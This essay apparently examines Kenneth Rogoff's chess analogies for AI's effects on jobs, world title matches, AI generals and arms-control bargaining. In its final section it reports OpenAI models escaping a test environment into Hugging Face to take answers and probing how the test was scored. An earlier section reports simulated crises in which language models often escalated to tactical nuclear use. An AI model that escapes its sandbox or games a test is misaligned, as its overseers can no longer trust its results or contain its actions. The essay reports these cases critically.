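Draws take over when both sides can keep up near-perfect play, as in correspondence chess. Silver and colleagues reported that even AlphaZero won only half its games with White in the 2017 match and drew 47 of its 50 with Black. People cannot play near-perfectly for a whole game, and they try to make it harder for each other. TechSpot describes top players combining engines with surprise and psychology. A player may pick an opening that the engine rates slightly lower because the opponent has probably not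 studied it.

There is some experimental evidence that the best players can learn new ideas from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that influenced its choice of moves. They kept those that were unusual in human play and could be taught to another version of the program, then found positions to illustrate each. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind, and all four improved. But the sample was very small, and no comparison group spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, so practice may explain part of the gain.

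The evidence from Go covers many more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professionals began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in their games after superhuman programs appeared. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. Those are also the easiest moves to memorize at home, so a new move may not be the player's own idea.

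By April 2025 Rogoff was less cheerful about this side of the game. "The computers just dominate the preparation," he told Cowen, meaning the analysis of opening moves that players do before a game. He thought this was why Carlsen had stopped defending his title. Carlsen favours Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game, but Rogoff found its positions weird and had trouble relating to them. He loved Cowen's suggestion to keep the normal starting position and let a computer choose the first few moves at random from perhaps 500 playable openings.

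Some invented numbers show why it might work. A player with 100 hours to prepare for an opponent who uses five openings can spend 20 hours on each. With 500 possible openings, the player would have 12 minutes for each.

Rogoff could hold both views without contradiction, since engines can make chess better to watch but more tedious to play for a living. To keep their jobs, other workers may also have to spend more of their time learning what a machine has already worked out.

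### From chess to other work

The economist Arnold Kling, in *Why humans can still play chess*, answered the 2018 column with his own explanation. Tic-tac-toe is not much of a game because anyone can remember the solution. A computer might one day store a complete solution to chess, but no person could, so a player can always push an opponent into positions where both have to think. Rogoff had told Kling that he once kept 30,000 whole games in "active memory", which is still nowhere near enough. Kling guessed that the solution would run to tens of thousands of variations. That is surely far too few, but a larger number would only strengthen his argument. The argument explains why people still enjoy playing chess, but not why anyone pays them to do it, which is the question that matters for jobs.

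People watch chess tournaments to see other people compete, but they pay for most other work to get a result. Someone who needs a tax return wants it to be correct and cheap, and will happily take it from a machine. A chess federation can ban engines because its audience is paying to see people play without them, but an accounting firm that banned AI would lose clients to firms that used it. Licensing rules can require a qualified person to sign the work, but they rarely stop that person from letting a machine do most of it. Sport and live music are similar to chess in this way, and so perhaps is some care of children and the sick, where people want another person in the room.

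Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, calls himself the first knowledge worker to lose a job to a machine in the AI era. But he lost only a match. He remained champion until 2000 and was still the world's top-rated player when he retired in 2005. A translator whose clients switch to software has no such protection. Kasparov accepts that Americans have reason to worry about their jobs, and much of his case for AI concerns medicine and safer cars.

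Garry Kasparov had earlier drawn a more direct lesson for work from "advanced chess", which he invented in 1998 and in which each player has a computer as a partner. In 2022 he called it a true model for many kinds of collaboration with AI. The model now fits chess itself poorly, because engines are so strong that a human partner adds very little.

Chess is also a very small occupation, though reliable counts of the people who make a living from it are hard to find. Roughly 2,000 people have earned the grandmaster title, many of whom do not support themselves by playing, and in 2012 Rogoff put the number of well-paid teachers in the thousands. The United States alone has tens of millions of white-collar workers. Even if audiences paid for many more human performers and parents paid for many more lessons, it would make little difference to those workers.

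Beginners are also better off in chess. A child can learn from a free engine without losing paid work to it. Junior economists have usually learned by doing work that somebody needed, and Furman worries about what happens to them if AI does that work instead.

### Rogoff's warnings about work

Since 2025 Rogoff has been much gloomier about jobs. When Cowen asked him how the United States might avoid a painful adjustment to its debts, he imagined AI working far better than anyone expected, with people like him quietly accepting government transfers instead of having jobs. In *China is digging out of a crisis*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people "just aren't that flexible", referring to Chinese workers who would have to leave construction, and he compared them with people who lose their jobs to AI.

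In a September 2025 interview with the Oliver Wyman Forum, Rogoff ranked AI above globalization for its effect on the labour force and said that people might no longer need to think. He said the internet had already made young people less inclined to remember things. Chess gives some reason to doubt that thinking will become unnecessary, since professionals can get an answer to any position from an engine in seconds and still study extremely hard. But they study because they have to play without the engine, and few other workers face a test like that.

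In *Kenneth Rogoff doubts that AI technology's contribution to tax revenues* (April 2026), Rogoff conceded that people might earn very good money doing what AI cannot. He doubted that workers would adapt quickly enough, though he allowed that white-collar workers might be more flexible than the factory workers who lost their jobs in recent decades. He mentioned chess only in a passage about AI generals. His June column from San Francisco, which did not mention chess, said that AI was "devouring mid-level white-collar workers like plankton", which he thought especially dangerous for India's outsourcing industry.

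American data did not show losses on that scale in mid-2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of a "bloodbath" in white-collar jobs.

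Young workers may be an exception. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers tried to control for problems at particular firms, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit some of these jobs. Both findings can be right, since workers that young are a small part of the labour force.

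*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change the economy by 2030. In the model, people displaced from cognitive work must search for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point if AI changes the economy only modestly, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why Rogoff's question about how fast workers can move to new occupations is so important.

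None of these later pieces returns to the 2018 argument. Rogoff could reconcile them with it fairly easily, because people can go on valuing human skill while many workers lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones. His 2012 account of chess included second-tier players who had to take up teaching. Even in the 2023 interview, he said he did not know which way things would go. Chess also had more than twenty years to adjust between the sponsors' doubts and the online boom.

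Rogoff (2026) comes closest to joining the two views in *Thriving in Today's Age of Abundance*, an article about Europe. He suggests that Europeans, with their long holidays and generous welfare states, could teach everyone else how to live well if AI makes work less central. But he quotes the chess saying "before the endgame, the gods have placed the middlegame" and warns that Europe must first find a way to reach that future.

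## Rivalry between states and AI in war, 2022 to 2026

After Carlsen announced in July 2022 that he would not defend his title, China's Ding Liren and Russia's Ian Nepomniachtchi were due to play for it. A month later, in *Chess and geopolitics in the supercomputer era*, which Diplomatic Courier reprinted, Rogoff wrote that superior supercomputing would probably decide the match as much as the players' ingenuity. He expected China's technology industry to help Ding enormously, and was less sure that Nepomniachtchi could still count on Russia's. He forecast that Ding would win, and added that a loss would suggest Chinese supercomputing was "perhaps not as advanced as we think".

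### One surprise in a short match

Rogoff had good reason to think that computers matter more in title matches than in tournaments. In a tournament, months of expensive analysis might produce a new idea that wins one game against one of many opponents, but the idea loses its surprise once other players see it. In a match of up to 14 games, a player who wins an early game can win the match by drawing all the others.

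Suppose two equal players draw 70% of their games and each win 15%. Winning the first game raises a player's chance of winning the match from 50% to about 69%, counting a tie as half a win. If the leader's cautious play raises the share of draws to 80%, the chance is about 73%. In a 14-game tournament between eight equal players, the same win raises a player's chance of finishing first by less, from 12.5% to about 24%, and the player also has to guess which of the seven opponents will play into the prepared line.

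Rogoff's example was the 2021 title match, for which Nepomniachtchi had tested ideas on Zhores, a supercomputer at the Skoltech institute in Moscow. By Rogoff's account, Nepomniachtchi nearly won two of the first five games. Carlsen defended both positions, won the sixth game and took the match 7.5–3.5.

Nepomniachtchi had already used Zhores to prepare for the tournament that made him challenger. According to Skoltech (2021), his team adapted existing chess engines to run on it and had access day and night. They could evaluate tens of millions of positions per second, a speed similar to Stockfish's in its 2018 match against AlphaZero, although speeds on different set-ups are not strictly comparable. Zhores ran Stockfish together with Leela, both of which anyone can download for free.

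Chessdom's *Chess bits* reports a different objection from Carlsen's coach, Peter Heine Nielsen. Arkady Dvorkovich, the president of the International Chess Federation, also headed the Skolkovo Foundation, which was connected with the supercomputer. Nielsen thought any help from the federation's leaders should be public.

### Did the match measure computing power?

Ding won the world title in Astana in April 2023. He drew the 14-game classical match 7–7 and won the rapid playoff 2.5–1.5, according to DW's *Ding Liren becomes first Chinese world chess champion* (2023). Rogoff's forecast was right, but his reason for it seems to have been wrong. Ding started preparing only after a poor tournament in January, and Nepomniachtchi, who led the match three times, was surprised at "how underprepared he was". Ding said afterwards that to keep the title he needed a strong team and "powerful computers",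 according to ChessBase's *Ding and Nepo in the press* (2023), which suggests that he did not have the full support of China's technology industry.

Ding even lost much of the preparation he had when, midway through the match, players found an anonymous account on Lichess, a free chess site, whose training games contained his opening ideas. Lichess' *World Chess Championship 2023* (2023) calls such a leak catastrophic and describes how Ding switched to offbeat openings that Nepomniachtchi had studied less. Ding drew five of the six remaining classical games and won the other. Surprise still mattered, but he got it by choosing neglected openings, which takes little computing.

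In Singapore in 2024, China's Ding lost the title to India's Gukesh by 7.5–6.5. The last game was heading for a draw until Ding made a huge mistake on move 55, FIDE (2024) reports. In the 2026 match, Uzbekistan's Sindarov led Gukesh by two points with four games left, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026). Title matches don't measure national computing power, since the title passed from China to India within twenty months and came close to passing to Uzbekistan without a matching shift in computing power.

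A single match would be weak evidence even if a country's computing power did help its player. Suppose Ding had a 55% chance of winning if China was ahead in supercomputing and a 45% chance if it was behind. Someone 70% sure that China was ahead should still have been about 66% sure if Ding lost.

The effect of computing is probably smaller than that, because top players can get nearly all the computing they can use. The best engines are free, and a server fast enough to run them well costs a few dollars an hour to rent. Zhores was a small part of Russia's computing. Skoltech's *HPC cluster* lists it as eighth in the country, at one petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations per second. China's Sunway TaihuLight had reached 93 petaflops in 2016. Two months after Rogoff's column, the United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China. A chess match could not show how much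 those restrictions would hurt, because training a leading AI model takes far more computing than chess preparation does.

### Two arguments about AI generals

Rogoff's 2022 column said little about war itself, beyond contrasting Russia's poor performance in Ukraine with China, which he called "the real deal" in military AI. In his September 2025 interview with the Oliver Wyman Forum, he used chess to argue about how armies would fight:

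1. Drones will soon fight without human operators.
2. Chess programs have shown that hyper-aggressive moves, which people think unreasonable, win.
3. Hyper-aggressive command will also win wars.
4. An army with a human general will eventually lose every time to one with an AI general.
5. Both sides will therefore adopt hyper-aggressive AI generals.

He left the third step unstated and put the last two as a question about how long this would take.

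He made a different argument in his April 2026 column on AI and tax revenues, which Arab News printed as *Will AI solve wealthy countries' debt woes?*:

1. Not even a world champion stands a chance against a computer at chess.
2. Human generals may be unable to match AI generals' reaction times and deep planning.
3. Armies will then let AI make the decisions, for fear of losing.
4. AI generals on both sides may escalate a conflict that human judgment would have settled more peacefully.

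Rogoff leaves the third step unstated here too. He concluded that military AI could undo all the technology's benefits unless states reach some kind of international agreement. The 2026 argument is better because it depends only on armies believing that human command is too slow, not on AI generals being aggressive.

### Does aggression win?

An engine plays the move it rates highest, which is often a quiet defensive one, though AlphaZero's games showed that engines also play some sacrifices most people would reject. Engines also differ in style. Ding told Zhi (2026), in *An interview with Ding Liren*, that Stockfish embodies "absolute rationality" but that other programs evaluate positions differently.

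Bold play works against people partly because they make mistakes under pressure. An engine facing an equally strong one usually finds the defence. The best engines now draw so often from balanced openings that the organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from unbalanced ones and have each engine play both sides. Chess is therefore much better evidence for Rogoff's claim that a person would lose to a machine than for his claim that aggression is the winning strategy once both sides have machines.

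Chess programs also sacrifice pieces readily because losing a piece matters only if it affects the result. AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result, so a win with three pieces left counted as much as a win with ten. A general might have to choose between a plan with a 60% chance of victory and 10,000 deaths on his own side, and another with a 55% chance and 1,000 deaths. A program that counted only victories would choose the first. Most governments would prefer the second, and they could train a program to choose it. How aggressive an AI general is would depend largely on the goal its makers set, although a government that feared defeat might set a ruthless one.

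Chess also differs from war because its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. In war, commanders often do not know where the enemy is, both sides can end up worse off, and they can negotiate at any point. At an event reported by Skoltech, Mark Glukhovsky, executive director of Russia's chess federation, called the analogy a misconception because nothing in chess is hidden.

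Hidden information limits what deep planning can achieve. Suppose an army can defend only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker who cannot see the defenders will pick the undefended pass half the time, however clever the attacker is. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will lose a significant share of the time. This counts against Rogoff's suggestion that human generals would never win. The argument is weaker if the AI general has thousands of drones, because it could use them to observe both passes.

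### What games can still teach armies

Programs have also beaten people at games with hidden information. In 2019 OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team video game in which much of the map is out of sight, beat the reigning world champions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, described its play in "AI's Inhuman Advantage", an article for the national-security website War on the Rocks. The program's agents coordinated their attacks very precisely and attacked far more constantly than human teams do. Scharre accepted that the tactics would not carry over to combat, but thought speed, precision and calculated risk-taking might.

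This is better evidence for Rogoff than chess is. So is a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It won mainly with head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, and the Dota program had practised for the equivalent of thousands of years in the same game it would play in competition. No army has a simulator of war that accurate, and a program trained in an inaccurate one might learn tactics that fail in the field.

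In a 2020 commentary for War on the Rocks, Andrew Lohn noted that computers had reduced the disadvantage of the chess player with the weaker starting position. If that carries over to war, AI would help defenders as well as attackers. Lohn also described how Robert Work, when he was US deputy defence secretary, had used chess teams of people and computers to promote a military strategy in which the machine prevents blunders while the human focuses on the big picture.

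According to Mind Matters' *Why AI Can't Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* (2019), computers first beat Kasparov about two decades before they beat teams of humans and computers. If the same happened in war, human generals with AI advisers would remain competitive long after unaided generals had no chance. Rogoff's 2025 argument leaves out this stage. But the stage ended in chess, and nothing suggests that it would last as long in war. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that beyond 2030 any army that keeps people "in the loop" will lose.

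How much speed matters depends on the decision. A person may be too slow to direct a swarm of drones against incoming missiles. The decision to start a war, widen it or accept a ceasefire usually takes hours or days, and a government gains little by making it in a second. The danger is that fast weapons could force leaders into one of these slower decisions, for instance if automated forces on both sides inflicted heavy losses on each other before any leader knew that fighting had begun.

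### Simulated crises

Chess programs provide no evidence about whether AI generals would escalate, because chess has no equivalent of backing down and keeping the peace. Researchers have studied this with language models instead. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, two models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

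At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give ground or surrender, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

These results fit Rogoff's fear of escalation, but they are far from showing what AI generals would do. Payne tested only three models, all of which their makers have since replaced, in games where no one could die. He also had no human players for comparison, so he could not test Rogoff's claim that people would do better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, when 214 national-security experts and language models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly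 resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. This partly supports Rogoff's claim, though the result is much less dramatic than Payne's figure of 95%.

### Could states agree to keep people in command?

Whether states could keep an agreement depends on what one of them would gain by breaking it. The table gives one state's payoff in an invented example where the other state faces the same choices.

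| | Rival keeps human generals | Rival uses AI generals |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep human generals** | 0 | −10 |
| **Use AI generals** | +2 | −6 |

A state does better with AI generals whether its rival keeps human generals (+2 instead of 0) or adopts AI ones (−6 instead of −10). Both states therefore adopt them and end up at −6, although both would have preferred 0. Rogoff fears this outcome, and avoiding it requires an enforceable agreement. If even the winner would suffer terrible losses, as in a nuclear war, the +2 might become −3. A state that trusts its rival to keep human generals then gains nothing by switching, though the states still need to reassure each other.

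A state would find it difficult to reassure its rivals that humans command its army, because the army could switch to AI command by changing its software. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) looks for warnings about AI in the history of arms control, starting with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Inspectors would find it even harder to prove that a command centre was not taking orders from a program.

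No binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. They gave their expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to report on the elements of a possible agreement. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution calling on the group to finish that work with a view to negotiations, but the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it.

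Even a successful treaty might not cover Rogoff's AI generals, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. A program that planned a whole campaign for an officer to approve could fall outside the treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came closer to addressing Rogoff's concern in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of principle with no way to verify compliance.

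### The race between AI companies

In the April 2026 column, Rogoff also wrote that AI developers cared more about gaining a lead in "what they see as a winner-take-all race" than about safety. He returned to the subject in August, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Rogoff wrote that the models were pursuing the goal they had been given, and that taking the answers from Hugging Face was easier than solving the problem. METR, an independent evaluator, reported later that month that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. On either account, they pursued a narrow goal well past the limits their makers intended, and Rogoff fears that AI generals would do the same.

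American companies' main argument against regulation is that it would let China win. Rogoff replied that if China can eventually copy or steal every American breakthrough, a permanent race is likely to end in disaster. He argued that lasting safety will require the kind of cooperation that produced nuclear arms control. His reply also gives reason to doubt that the winner will take all, since a lead is worth much less if rivals can copy it.

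Some company leaders now say similar things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models. Neither statement commits a company to stop if its rivals carry on.

Rogoff does not derive his view of this race from chess, and he does not mention the game in the August column. He could, though, have used Leela, the free copy of AlphaZero, as an example from chess.
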